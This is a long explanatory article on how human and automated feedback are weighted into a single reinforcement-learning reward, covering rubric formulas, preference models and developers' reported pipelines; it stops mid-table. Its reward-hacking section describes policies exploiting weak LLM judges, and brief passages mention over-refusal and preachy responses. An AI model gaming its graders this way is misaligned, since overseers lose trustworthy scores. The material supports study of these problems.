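# Combining Human and Automated Feedback in One Training Score: Weights, Human Anchors and Their Effects on Model Behaviour

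## How several judgments of a response become one training score

A large language model first learns to continue text by training on an enormous body of documents, in a stage called pretraining. After pretraining, a model is as likely to continue a question with more questions as to answer it. Developers therefore add a second stage, post-training. This usually starts with examples of good answers for the model to imitate, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a training program adjusts it based on each answer's score.

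The score is a single number that can combine many judgments. A second language model may have checked the answer against a list of requirements, another model may have predicted how much people would like it, and users may have clicked a thumbs-up on similar answers. Developers have to decide how much weight to give each of these signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the relative weights shape the trained model's behaviour.

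### Learning from a single number

Researchers call the model in training the policy. In the loop that OpenAI describes for ChatGPT, the policy writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely and the lower-rated ones less likely. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on writing grading criteria automatically, formally defines the goal as the highest possible average score over all the prompts in the training set and the responses that the policy tends to give to them.

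A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word-piece as it writes, so any finished response has a probability too. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reduces the training update to the direction in which the model's parameters would have to move to make that response more probable, multiplied by a number for how good the response was. A positive number moves the parameters in that direction, a negative number moves them the opposite way, and a larger number moves them further.

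In this loop, only the total score affects the policy's training. The policy receives neither a corrected answer nor the reasons a response lost marks. If one response loses 0.2 for leaving out a safety warning and another loses 0.2 for a condescending tone, the optimiser receives the same deduction for both.

The number in the update is usually a comparison, too. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced and that most recent work on graded criteria uses, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt, and each response's "advantage" is its distance from the group's average:

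advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

If four responses score 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.21, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. Training makes the best response more likely and the worst less likely, while the middle two contribute nothing to the update. Adding 0.1 to all four scores would not change the advantages. If all four responses score the same, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update.

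Lambert points out that dividing by the standard deviation enlarges the advantages on prompts where nearly every response succeeds or nearly every response fails. Some researchers drop the division for that reason, but they then get a weaker signal from hard prompts where only one response in many is correct. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), takes more memory than GRPO because it estimates the expected score with an extra model instead of using the group's average.

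Most versions of this training also penalise the policy for assigning probabilities very different from those of a frozen copy made before reinforcement learning. This is usually called the KL penalty, because the difference is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Developers use it because the score is only a proxy for quality, and a policy that moves far from its starting point can find odd text that scores well. Lambert notes that the penalty has become less common as training has shifted toward reasoning tasks with checkable answers, where many teams switch it off.

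### A score from people's choices

Reinforcement learning can use thousands or even millions of batches of responses, far more than people could rate as they appear. The standard solution is to collect human judgments beforehand and train a model to predict them. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. A preference reward model, typically a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number, then learns to give the picked response a higher score than the other.

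The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, and the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores one point higher than B, and to 95% if A scores three points higher. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the person's actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if that probability was 73%, and 1.31 if it was only 27%.

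Lambert's RLHF Book stresses that only the difference between two scores enters the formula. A model that scored every response a hundred points higher would predict the same choices. The scores have no natural zero and no ceiling, so a designer who wants to add them to marks on a scale from zero to one must first rescale them. Differences in scale between signals can change how much each one counts without the designer noticing.

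The result is a holistic score, a single judgment of the whole response. It is also a model's prediction of what people would have chosen. When a composite reward (a single number built from several judgments) has a "human" component, that component is usually a prediction of this kind, made without any person reading the response.

### A score from written criteria

A language model can also grade responses directly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which helped to establish the practice, describes three methods: the judge picks the better of two answers, scores a single answer, or grades with a reference solution at hand. Pairwise comparison scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Single scores can miss subtle differences between answers and tend to shift when the judge model changes.

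A rubric makes the single score less arbitrary by splitting it up. It lists graded criteria, each a stated requirement that the LLM judge marks as met or not met, and attaches a weight to each. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, gave the formula that much later work follows:

rubric score = (sum of weight × mark) / (sum of weights)

Each criterion gets a mark of 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. Dividing the weighted sum of these marks by the total weight keeps the score between 0 and 1, whether a prompt has seven criteria or twenty. Gunjal and colleagues had language models use reference answers to write a rubric for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific prompts, and label each criterion by importance. They then converted the labels to weights: 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.8 for pitfalls to avoid.

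Other teams weight criteria differently. *RubricArmor* gives every criterion the same weight, so the score is the fraction of criteria met. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) gives undesirable properties negative weights and credits a response for lacking them. This has the same effect as the positive wording Gunjal and colleagues chose for their pitfalls ("avoids misinformation").

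Gunjal and colleagues also tried replacing the sum with a single overall rating from 1 to 10, for which the judge sees the whole rubric and decides how to balance the criteria. On a thousand-example subset of the medical benchmark HealthBench, a policy trained this way scored 0.319, against 0.298 for one trained on the explicit sum with the same rubrics. The overall rating also did better in their other three comparisons, though some of the gaps were within the noise. However, it doesn't show how much each criterion counted, so the explicit sum remains the natural starting point for anyone who wants to know or control the weights.

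### Adding the two together

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether they can take ibuprofen for back pain. The rubric has three criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues use for essential, important and optional items. A preference reward model has also scored each response, and the designer has rescaled that score to between 0 and 1.

| | Weight | Response A | Response B |
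|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of bleeding | 1.0 | pass | pass |
| Names paracetamol as the usual alternative and advises checking with a pharmacist | 0.7 | pass | fail |
| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 0.3 | pass | pass |
| Rubric score | | 2.0 / 2.0 = 1.00 | 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65 |
| Human-preference score | | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| R = 0.7 × rubric + 0.3 × human | | **0.82** | 0.725 |
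| R = 0.3 × rubric + 0.7 × human | | 0.58 | **0.825** |

Response A is complete but reads like a package leaflet, while Response B is warm and clear but recommends no painkiller. A scores higher when the rubric's share of the weight is above about 0.59, and B scores higher when it is below, even though the responses and the judges' marks stay the same. A designer who split the weight equally, perhaps thinking this was neutral, would therefore train the policy toward B.

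Under GRPO, the flip has a larger effect than the totals suggest. In a group of just these two responses, the higher-scoring one gets an advantage of +1 and the other gets −1, however narrow the margin. Reversing the weights therefore swaps which response training encourages and which it discourages. The effect is less extreme in larger groups, where advantages depend on the distances between scores as well as their order.

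The arithmetic can't determine which order is right. A doctor might insist on A, and its low preference score could mean that people found it hard to follow or merely that they like a friendly tone. Turning several scores into one number, which researchers call scalarisation, always involves a judgment about how much of one quality to give up for another. *Focal Reward* (2026) treats scalarisation as a research problem in its own right and studies how to add up the marks when the rubric and the judge are held fixed.

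Published composites have the same form as the example, though often with no human term. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to search for sources and write research reports, adds a rubric score to rewards for correct format, good citations and sufficient use of search. The rubric gets the largest weight because it provides the main signal about content. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) combines six marks from an LLM judge to make labels for training a reward model. The weights are 0.25 each for following instructions and factual correctness, 0.20 for completeness, and 0.10 each for clarity, conciseness and safety. Both papers weight automated judgments against each other, so their weights are no guide to how much a human judgment should count.

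### Why designers use both

The most obvious reason to automate grading is price. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human preference label costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. Rubrics also let a developer see which criterion a low-scoring response failed, whereas a preference score of 0.4 comes with no explanation. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, say that rubrics are meant to solve this opacity and the loss of detail in a single preference score. Rubrics are quick to revise, too. If a medical model omits drug interactions, a developer can write a new criterion in a minute, while training a preference model to catch the same omission requires collecting new comparisons.

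The case for keeping human judgment is that it can account for qualities nobody wrote into the rubric. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) argues that a rubric written before training cannot anticipate every pattern in the responses. Rubrics also tend to cover what a good response contains more than what it should avoid. In the warfarin example, no criterion covers tone, length or whether a frightened patient could follow the advice. A person comparing the two responses notices all of these without being told to.

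Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data is noisy but has little bias, while AI-generated preference data has little noise but more bias. Noise tends to cancel out over many training examples, but bias pushes in the same direction every time, so more data of the same kind will not remove it. The rule probably understates the bias on the human side somewhat when a reward model replaces human raters. Gunjal and colleagues cite work in which such models relied on response length, formatting quirks and the habits of particular annotators.

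Little research has examined how much human and how much AI feedback to use, and Lambert knows of no study that has focused on the balance between the two across a broad range of tasks. Academic studies often find that AI preferences work about as well as human ones, yet leading companies still treat their human data as a competitive advantage.

### Reward hacking

Every score described so far is a proxy for something that nobody can measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the training score while moving away from what the score was meant to measure. It requires no intent, because the update makes high-scoring responses more likely even when their scores are high only because of a grading error.

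*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes the judge's score as a sum:

judge's score = true quality + bias + random noise

The bias term includes a judge's preference for long answers, flattery, or responses containing claims that they are correct. Hacking occurs when training raises the average of that term. A constant bias does not cause hacking. If a judge scores every response 0.1 too high, the excess disappears when GRPO subtracts the group's mean. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tests for hacking by grading the same responses with the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family, then checking whether the gap between their scores widens during training. A fixed bias in either judge could not cause that widening.

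Mahmoud and colleagues measured how large the effect can get by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and scientific prompts with rubric scores alone. The scores came from either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular checkpoints, they asked three frontier models whether the policy deserved credit for the criteria on which it had just begun to earn it. With the weak judge, the share of these criteria that all three rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb. The frontier models can also be wrong, but results on HealthBench, which was not used in training, supported their verdicts. The medical policy trained with the weak judge peaked on HealthBench partway through training and then lost a quarter of its gain.

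The most common error, in about a third of the cases, was giving full credit for a criterion that asked for two things when the response supplied only one. The second criterion in the warfarin example also asks for two things. If Response B told the patient to check with a pharmacist but never mentioned paracetamol, a judge might make this error and raise its rubric score from 0.65 to 1.00. Under the 0.7 and 0.3 weights, its total would then be 0.97, well above Response A's.

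### What "anchor" means

One proposed defence is to tie the automated score to something steadier, usually called an "anchor". Papers use the word for quite different things, none of which implies that a person has judged the response. In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025), the anchor is the rubric itself. In *AMARIS* (2026), a system that rewrites its rubrics during training, it is a set of criteria that the system may not alter. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (2026), it is a response with a known score, placed in the judge's instructions as a reference point for the judge's scale. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026), it is a model against which an evaluator compares all the others. The "anchor labels" in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* come from a reward model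 and two LLM judges.

The term *human anchor* has a narrower meaning here. It is an overall human judgment that designers keep in the composite reward, or use to calibrate it, so that automated grading cannot drift away from what people value. The 0.3 × human term in the warfarin example is an anchor kept in the reward, though an indirect one, since a preference model supplies the number. Calibration instead corrects the automated marks before they are added up. *APTER* (2026), a post-training method built on expert-written criteria, allows human annotations, where they exist, to replace or adjust the judge's marks on individual criteria. Because people judge one criterion at a time in this process, it would count as a human anchor only if they also judged the response as a whole.

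Calibration may not need many labels. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fitted corrections to LLM judges' scores using 20 to 320 human-annotated examples, and the corrected scores matched human judgments better than the raw ones on every dataset and measure it tested. However, the paper used these scores for evaluation and did not train a policy against them.

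## Where in the training pipeline human and automated feedback are joined

The formulas in the warfarin example join the two kinds of feedback after each response has a rubric score and a human-preference score. Developers can also join them earlier, by training one preference model on choices made by people and by AI, or keep them separate, by giving each its own prompts or its own stage of training. Depending on the method, "the balance" may refer to a coefficient, a share of labels, a share of prompts or a number of training steps.

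### One preference model, two kinds of label

Developers train a preference model the same way whether people or a language model made the comparisons. They can therefore combine both sets of comparisons, train one preference model on them, and use its output as the only score in reinforcement learning.

At Anthropic, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) combined human and automated labels in *Constitutional AI*, dividing them by subject. Crowdworkers supplied 135,296 comparisons of which response was more helpful. A language model supplied all 182,831 comparisons of which was more harmless, about 57% of the total. For each of these, the model received a conversation, two responses and one of 16 written principles drawn at random. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the probabilities the model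 gave to the two responses as labels.

Probability labels such as 0.7 and 0.3 gave much better results than the same labels rounded to 1 and 0. When the labelling model reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, and policies trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. Restricting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% fixed this. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that restriction limits the target gap between two responses' scores to ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4 points. An 80% label calls for a gap of about 1.4 points, and an outright choice pushes the scores apart without limit. Two pools of labels of equal size can therefore have quite different influence on the final scores.

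The share of labels acts as a weight only where both sources judge the same responses. Suppose a developer collects many labels on the two warfarin answers, and people always pick the warm Response B while an LLM judge with the rubric always picks the complete Response A. If 70% of the labels are human, the best-fitting preference model scores B about 0.85 points above A. The order flips at exactly one half, because each choice counts equally, whether the losing answer was slightly cold or left out the main painkiller. In the explicit sum, the order flipped at a rubric share of 0.59 because the sizes of the score gaps counted.

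In *Constitutional AI* the people and the model judged different prompts, so the 57% is not a weight in this sense. The preference model learned to score answers to ordinary requests mostly from the human labels, and answers to prompts written to provoke harm mostly from the AI labels. More AI labels would probably have made it more accurate on provocative prompts without making harmlessness count for more on every prompt. The mix of prompts in reinforcement learning was a second way to control the balance between the two kinds of feedback, and slightly more than half of those prompts were provocative.

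Crowdworkers judged the resulting policies less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than policies trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Two problems with the comparison weaken it as evidence for AI labels. First, the human-labelled policies were trained under one standard and tested under another. The workers who gave the older human labels were told simply to pick the more harmless response, which was often evasive, while those who evaluated the finished policies were told to prefer answers that engaged with the question. Second, the human-labelled policies started from a plain pretrained model, whereas the policies trained with AI labels started from a model already trained on revised, less harmful answers.

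### Choosing a labeller for each comparison

A developer can also decide for each comparison whether a person or a model should judge it, rather than dividing labels by subject. *Hybrid Preferences* (2024) does this by training a model to predict the quality of the preference model that a given split of human and model labels would produce. It then uses the predictions to choose which comparisons to send to people.

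*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a looser arrangement, in which people label comparisons with the help of external tools and frontier language models, and their verified labels guide the language models that annotate further comparisons. The process repeats, with new human labels added along the way. Counting labels would be a poor way to measure the human share of such a dataset, because people's labels may be influenced by a model's suggestions, and models' labels by the human examples they were shown.

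In both cases the output is one pool of comparisons and one preference model. The designer sets the budget for human labels and the rule for which comparisons receive them. Routing makes most sense when human and AI labels estimate the same thing but human labels cost more. If the two differ systematically on, say, how blunt medical advice should be, the routing rule also determines whose preferences prevail on medical prompts, and the finished preference model contains no record of that choice.

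### Separate scores, added during training

DeepMind's Sparrow, a dialogue agent built to look up information, is an early case of keeping the scores separate until reinforcement learning. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), its developers divided good conduct into plain-language rules. Raters chose which response they preferred and, separately, judged whether a response broke a particular rule. The developers used these judgements to train preference models and a rule model that estimated the chance of a violation. During reinforcement learning, they put the models' scores on a common scale and added them.

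Both of Sparrow's scores came from models of human judgment. Sparrow therefore shows how to combine a holistic score with a score for specific rules, but not how much weight to give human judgment relative to AI judgment. Training on preferences alone made Sparrow break the rules more often, which shows why the developers also wanted a rule score.

Adding scores at this point gives the designer a coefficient for each one. Changing a coefficient requires retraining the policy but not the two scoring models. The designer can also track each score during training and see if the preference score is rising while the rule-following score falls, which a single pooled preference model would not show. OpenAI's later rule-based rewards combine graded rules with a preference score at the same point, while Meta used a rule to switch between a safety score and a helpfulness score for Llama 2.

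### Separate prompts, each with its own reward

A developer can also avoid adding the two kinds of score by giving each response only one. In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), rules check the answers to certain mathematics problems, test cases check code, and a reward model scores requests with no definite answer, such as creative writing.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), on the company's first widely known reasoning model, carried the division further. Each general prompt belonged to either a helpfulness dataset or a safety dataset and received only that dataset's reward. The paper writes the whole as a sum:

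reward = reasoning reward + general reward + language reward

In DeepSeek's composite reward, the reasoning term applies to a mathematics problem, the general term applies to a request for a poem, and the language term applies to both. The terms have equal weights. The language term measures the proportion of words in the model's reasoning that are in the intended language, and DeepSeek added it because the model had been mixing languages. In a test on a smaller model, it slightly lowered coding performance and left mathematics performance about the same. DeepSeek kept it because people find the output easier to read.

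For prompts with a single reward, this arrangement avoids much of the problem of rewards having different scales. Because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, multiplying every score on a prompt by ten doesn't change the advantages. A pass-or-fail check and a preference score with a ten-point range therefore produce advantages of similar size. The designer adjusts how many prompts of each kind go into training. Meta has also used separate prompt sets for different aims.

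The drawback is that the two reward models never score the same answer. If the warfarin question is in the helpfulness set, the safety model does not score the response, so omitting the bleeding risk lowers the reward only to the extent that the helpfulness model happens to penalise it.

*AgentOmnia* (2026), which concerns models that carry out long tasks with tools, makes the division less strict with a "reward router". The router uses the data attached to each task to send the model's attempt to a rule check, a rubric or both. If a rule check fails to run, an LLM judge grades the attempt instead. In their experiments, the developers convert both rule and rubric rewards to 0 or 1, which puts them on the same scale but removes partial credit. Neither route includes an overall human judgment.

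### Separate stages

DeepSeek also separated the rewards in time when training DeepSeek-R1. The second of the two reinforcement-learning stages ran for 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek introduced general prompts and preference-based rewards only in the last 400. The developers had found that longer training on the preference reward could lead to reward hacking. An appendix shows that the helpfulness score rose while the model's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, declined.

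That is good evidence that training on a preference reward for too long can damage reasoning. It is weaker evidence on whether 400 steps is the right number, or on whether people would have liked the over-trained responses less, since Codeforces does not measure people's preferences.

DeepSeek generated the preference data for its helpfulness model by asking DeepSeek-V3, an earlier language model, to compare pairs of responses. DeepSeek-V3 judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs with a clear average difference. They also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses so that the helpfulness model would not simply learn to reward long answers. The final set had 66,000 pairs. They trained the safety model on 106,000 prompts with responses marked safe or unsafe under written guidelines. DeepSeek's staging therefore limits the use of a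 learned holistic score that was itself automated, and does not show that human feedback belongs at the end.

Other developers order their stages similarly. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), from the chip company NVIDIA, describes training the model first to imitate good answers, then with reinforcement learning in many task environments at once, and then with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Designers can adjust the length and order of separate stages. With a copy of the policy saved just before the preference stage, they could change DeepSeek-R1's last 400 steps, for example, without repeating the first 1,300. But later training can erase what earlier training achieved. The Chinese developer Z.ai says it added a final repair stage to the training of its model GLM-5 for this reason. In that stage, the policy learns from copies of itself saved at the end of earlier stages.

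### What recent technical reports disclose

Technical reports from 2026 combine several of these routes, and they are more forthcoming about the ingredients than about the amounts.

*GLM-5* (2026) describes the most explicit mixture of signals. For general conversation, Z.ai wants the policy to be correct, emotionally perceptive and good at particular tasks such as translation or role-play. It blends three sources of reward. Rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. "Outcome reward models" give steady scores efficiently, but a policy can learn to exploit superficial patterns in their scoring. "Generative reward models", language models that produce an evaluation, are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more from one evaluation to the next. Z.ai argues that the blend offsets the weaknesses of each.

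The argument is plausible, but Z.ai gives no formula or weights for the blend. It also doesn't say whether people or AI systems supplied the labels for the outcome reward models, so the human share can't be estimated even roughly. Z.ai calls correctness a prerequisite for the other goals, which could mean that wrong answers are vetoed, that correctness has a large weight, or only that Z.ai intended to put it first. The company discloses a little more about its earlier reasoning stage, where it kept mathematics, science, code and tool use roughly balanced and graded each attempt as a pass or a fail.

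GLM-5's training also uses answers written by human experts as "stylistic and qualitative anchors". Z.ai had noticed that optimising on model-written text alone leads to verbose, formulaic prose. The expert answers serve a similar purpose to human anchors, but they are not anchors in the sense used here because they are examples of good writing rather than judgments of the policy's responses.

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a different solution. NVIDIA first trained one policy on all its task environments together. As the number of environments grew, each contributed only a few examples to a batch, and balancing them became harder. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist "teachers", including one for chat and one for following instructions and staying factual, and then merged their skills into a single student. The student writes a response, the teacher for that subject assigns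 a probability to each word-piece, and training moves the student's probabilities toward the teacher's. In simplified form, the student maximises

sum over subjects of λ × (average closeness to that subject's teacher)

where λ is the share of examples, or the weight in the training loss, that a subject receives. A designer who wants human-preference training to count for more can raise λ for the chat teacher. NVIDIA defines λ in its account of the method but does not give the values there.

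Even if the values of λ were known, they would explain only part of the results. On a test of avoiding invented facts, the student rose from 46.3 to 78.7, against 87.0 for the relevant teacher. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it rose only from 25.6 to 26.7, although the teacher scored 32.1. NVIDIA attributes the small gain to the fact that a teacher can only grade what the student writes, so it helps little where the student rarely attempts the right line of reasoning.

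The chat teacher's own training also balances aims without using a coefficient. NVIDIA's generative reward model compares two responses, using several written principles if needed. It scores them on each principle and then reaches an overall judgment, and only the overall score becomes reward. The model itself determines how much each principle counts, as in the single overall rating that Gunjal and colleagues tested. After each round, NVIDIA looked for weaknesses in the policy and could revise the principles without retraining the reward model. NVIDIA also saw larger policies exploit smaller reward models more often, so it built this one from Nemotron 3 Ultra itself.

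The instruction-following teacher comes closest to using preferences as an anchor. Most of its rewards come from programs or LLM judges that check whether a response followed instructions, or from training it to abstain when unsure. NVIDIA added preference-based training to stop the policy from collapsing into narrow habits that satisfy the checks. The account doesn't include the proportion of preference-based training or a comparison with a teacher trained without it.

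*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reduces the role of human feedback the most. DeepSeek dropped conventional preference reward models. For tasks that rules cannot check, it wrote rubric-guided training data and used the policy itself as a generative reward model, so the policy learns to judge and to answer at the same time. DeepSeek reports needing only a "minimal" set of human annotations, but the passage gives neither their number nor the rubric weights. The company credits the policy's own reasoning with making the scores robust. Having an unrelated judge grade the same responses would help test this, because a policy that grades its own work may well miss the same errors it makes when answering. Like NVIDIA, DeepSeek then merges specialist models by training one model to learn from them, which replaces the mixed reinforcement-learning stage it used for the previous version.

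### Changing the balance afterwards

The routes differ most in how much work a change of mind costs.

| Where the feedback is joined | What sets the balance | What a change requires |
|---|---|---|
| Labels for one preference model | Number and confidence of labels from each source | A new preference model, then a new policy run |
| Scores added during training | Coefficients | A new policy run |
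| Separate prompt sets | Share of prompts | A new policy run |
| Separate stages | Length and order of stages | A rerun from the first stage that changes |
| Specialist teachers | Weight or share of examples for each teacher | A rerun of the merging stage |

Pooling labels is the least flexible option, and it loses information. Once a preference model has been trained on comparisons based on written principles, the developer can no longer tell from a low score which principle a response broke, and cannot delete one principle or double its weight. The preference model also may not apply the principles correctly to responses unlike those in its training data.

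Anthropic's experience shows that AI labels can be easier to revise than human ones. Over-trained policies in *Constitutional AI* scolded users and added stock reassurances such as "you are valued", so Bai and colleagues rewrote some principles to discourage this. With AI labels, such a revision requires new automated labels and a new preference model, but no new human work. The human harmlessness labels still reflected an old instruction that had favoured evasive answers, and updating them would have required people to judge the responses again.

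Distillation into a preference model has practical advantages. Bai and colleagues found that drawing on 16 principles made the preference model more robust than using one principle for every label, so some of the blurring was useful. A preference model also scores a response in one quick pass, while a generative judge has to write out its assessment. *AgentOmnia* identifies that kind of grading as a primary bottleneck in large-scale rubric-based training. A generative reward model that rereads its principles each time, like NVIDIA's, keeps the rules editable but scores every response more slowly.

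## Adding graded rules to a human preference model: OpenAI's rule-based rewards step by step

Adding scores during training is the most fully documented public method of combining human and automated feedback, because OpenAI has published a worked example with its formula, its rules and a run that went wrong. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) took a preference reward model trained on people's judgments of helpfulness and added a score for following safety rules, with a language model as the grader.

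The idea dates from GPT-4. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a classifier, a version of GPT-4, that sorted each response using a human-written multiple-choice rubric, with options such as a refusal in the desired style, a refusal in an undesired style, disallowed content, or a safe answer. The policy earned extra reward for refusing harmful requests and for answering safe ones. OpenAI calculated the weights of this extra reward to overcome unwanted preferences in the human-trained reward model. The 2024 paper explains how such a calculation works.

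OpenAI says in *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* that it has used the method since GPT-4's launch, including for GPT-4o mini. For GPT-5, it changed the formula to multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score instead of adding the two (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). OpenAI's post of the same name presents this as a further step after rule-based rewards. Academic papers have also built on the idea. *AutoRule* (2025) extracts rules from a model's written reasoning, and *QUBRIC* (2026) designs prompts and rubrics together. The 2024 paper therefore describes how the method began but is no guide to how OpenAI weights its rewards today.

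### From a behaviour policy to yes-or-no questions

Mu and colleagues wanted to avoid a problem with asking people which response is safer. In one of their experiments, some annotators favoured responses to messages about self-harm that gave a US suicide hotline number, which is useless to people elsewhere. Lilian Weng, a co-author, told VentureBeat that raters can't follow a vague instruction to pick the safer response, and that making it precise means writing the same rules one would give a model.

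The researchers began with a written policy covering erotic content, hate speech, criminal advice and self-harm. It assigns each kind of request one of three response types. A "hard refusal" is a brief apology and a statement that the model can't help. A "soft refusal", for people who may be at risk of self-harm, acknowledges the person's feelings and gently encourages them to seek help, but does not supply methods. "Comply" covers ordinary requests and safe ones that look dangerous, such as a request to classify hateful text.

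They then split the policy into 21 propositions that are each true or false of a response, such as "contains a short apology", "contains judgmental language" and "provides a complete and accurate response to the request". The same proposition can count for or against a response, depending on the type of response the policy calls for. For example, a soft refusal should encourage the user to seek professional help, but a hard refusal should not. They used narrow propositions because they had found that language models were more accurate at answering one specific question than at rating a response against a long policy.

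For each proposition, the grader answers yes or no, and the training program records the probability that the grader gave to "yes". A doubtful case can therefore count as 0.6, whereas it would have to count as 1 or 0 under the rubrics of Gunjal and colleagues. The program also combines these probabilities to estimate how likely the response is to belong to each of five broader classes, from "ideal" down to "disallowed". Together, the propositions and classes give 20 numerical features for a hard refusal, 23 for a soft refusal and 18 for a prompt that the policy should answer.

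People contributed little directly to the grading. The researchers labelled 518 responses by hand and reworded the grader's questions until its answers agreed well with their labels. The largest grader averaged 93.6% accuracy on these responses, which is probably a little high because the questions had been tuned on them. The grader was a model fine-tuned only to be helpful, which identified disallowed content more precisely.

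### Fitting the weights to the total

The training score adds the rules to the preference score:

R_total = R_human + sum of (wᵢ × φᵢ)

R_human is the score from the preference reward model. People ranked its training responses only for helpfulness, and none of the requests were unsafe. Each φᵢ is one of the grader's features, and wᵢ is its weight, which can be negative. R_human always has a coefficient of 1, so the nominal balance between human and automated feedback depends on the size of the rule weights.

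To find those weights, Mu and colleagues needed responses whose correct order they already knew. They had a model write four responses to each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request that should be refused under the policy, one response was a perfect refusal, two were refusals with randomly chosen faults such as a judgmental tone, and one contained the disallowed content. Automated filters checked each response for the intended traits, and the model tried again if any were missing. The policy determines the order of the four responses, so nobody had to rank them.

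The fitting procedure takes every pair in which one response should beat the other and applies a hinge loss:

loss = max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better))

The hinge loss is zero if the better response leads by at least one point. Otherwise it equals the amount by which the lead falls short of one point. The researchers fitted the weights to minimize the average loss over all pairs. Unlike the Bradley-Terry penalty, the hinge loss does not reward a lead wider than one point. The researchers also applied weight decay, which pulls unnecessary weights toward zero. With so few weights to fit, the calculation takes a couple of minutes on a laptop. About 300 prompts per category would have been enough for a low error rate.

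The loss contains R_total rather than the rule score alone because the rules have to correct the preference model's errors. Suppose a user asks for malware, and the policy calls for a brief, neutral refusal. The numbers below are invented and assume that the grader gives every proposition a probability of 0 or 1.

| Response | Preference score | Penalty fitted to rules alone | Total | Penalty fitted to the total | Total |
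|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief, neutral refusal | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Judgmental refusal | 0.8 | −1.0 | −0.2 | −1.3 | −0.5 |
| Working malware | 2.0 | −2.0 | 0.0 | −3.5 | −1.5 |

Penalties of 1 and 2 alone put the responses in the right order, one point apart. But once the training program adds the preference scores, the malware scores higher than the judgmental refusal, because the preference model rewards helpful answers and the user asked for malware. Fitting the penalties to the total score raises them to 1.3 and 3.5, which restores the order.

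A preference model trained by cautious raters might instead score the three responses 2.0, 0.9 and −0.5. Each score is already more than a point above the next, so the loss is zero without any penalty. Weights fitted to the rules alone would be the same for both preference models, making them too weak for one and unnecessary for the other. OpenAI says it aims to enforce the safety preferences without changing the final reward more than necessary. This lets the human-trained model still influence qualities such as writing style.

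The method also accounts for preference scores having no natural scale. If every preference score were ten times larger, the fit would produce larger rule weights to compensate, although a one-point lead would then mean much less.

A developer can check the combined reward before starting reinforcement learning. On synthetic responses held out from the fitting, the helpful-only preference model did not separate perfect refusals, faulty refusals and disallowed content. With the rules from the largest grader added, a flawed response outranked the ideal one in only 0.3% of comparisons for hard refusals, 0.5% for soft refusals and 1.5% for prompts that deserved an answer. This tests the reward only on the kinds of response the researchers thought to generate. A policy in training may produce other kinds, which the combined reward may rank incorrectly.

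### Results against human safety data

Mu and colleagues compared three large policies. The helpful-only policy had no safety training beyond what was part of its helpfulness training. For the human-data policy, annotators who knew the rules well rated four responses to each safety prompt from 1 to 7. The researchers combined these ratings with the helpfulness comparisons to train one preference model. The rule-based policy used the sum described above.

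Members of the research team then judged the policies' responses to 353 prompts without knowing which policy had produced each one. "Not unsafe" is the share of responses without disallowed content, and "not over-refusing" is the share of safe requests that the policy answered. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low.

| Policy | Not unsafe | Not over-refusing | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
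| Helpful-only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
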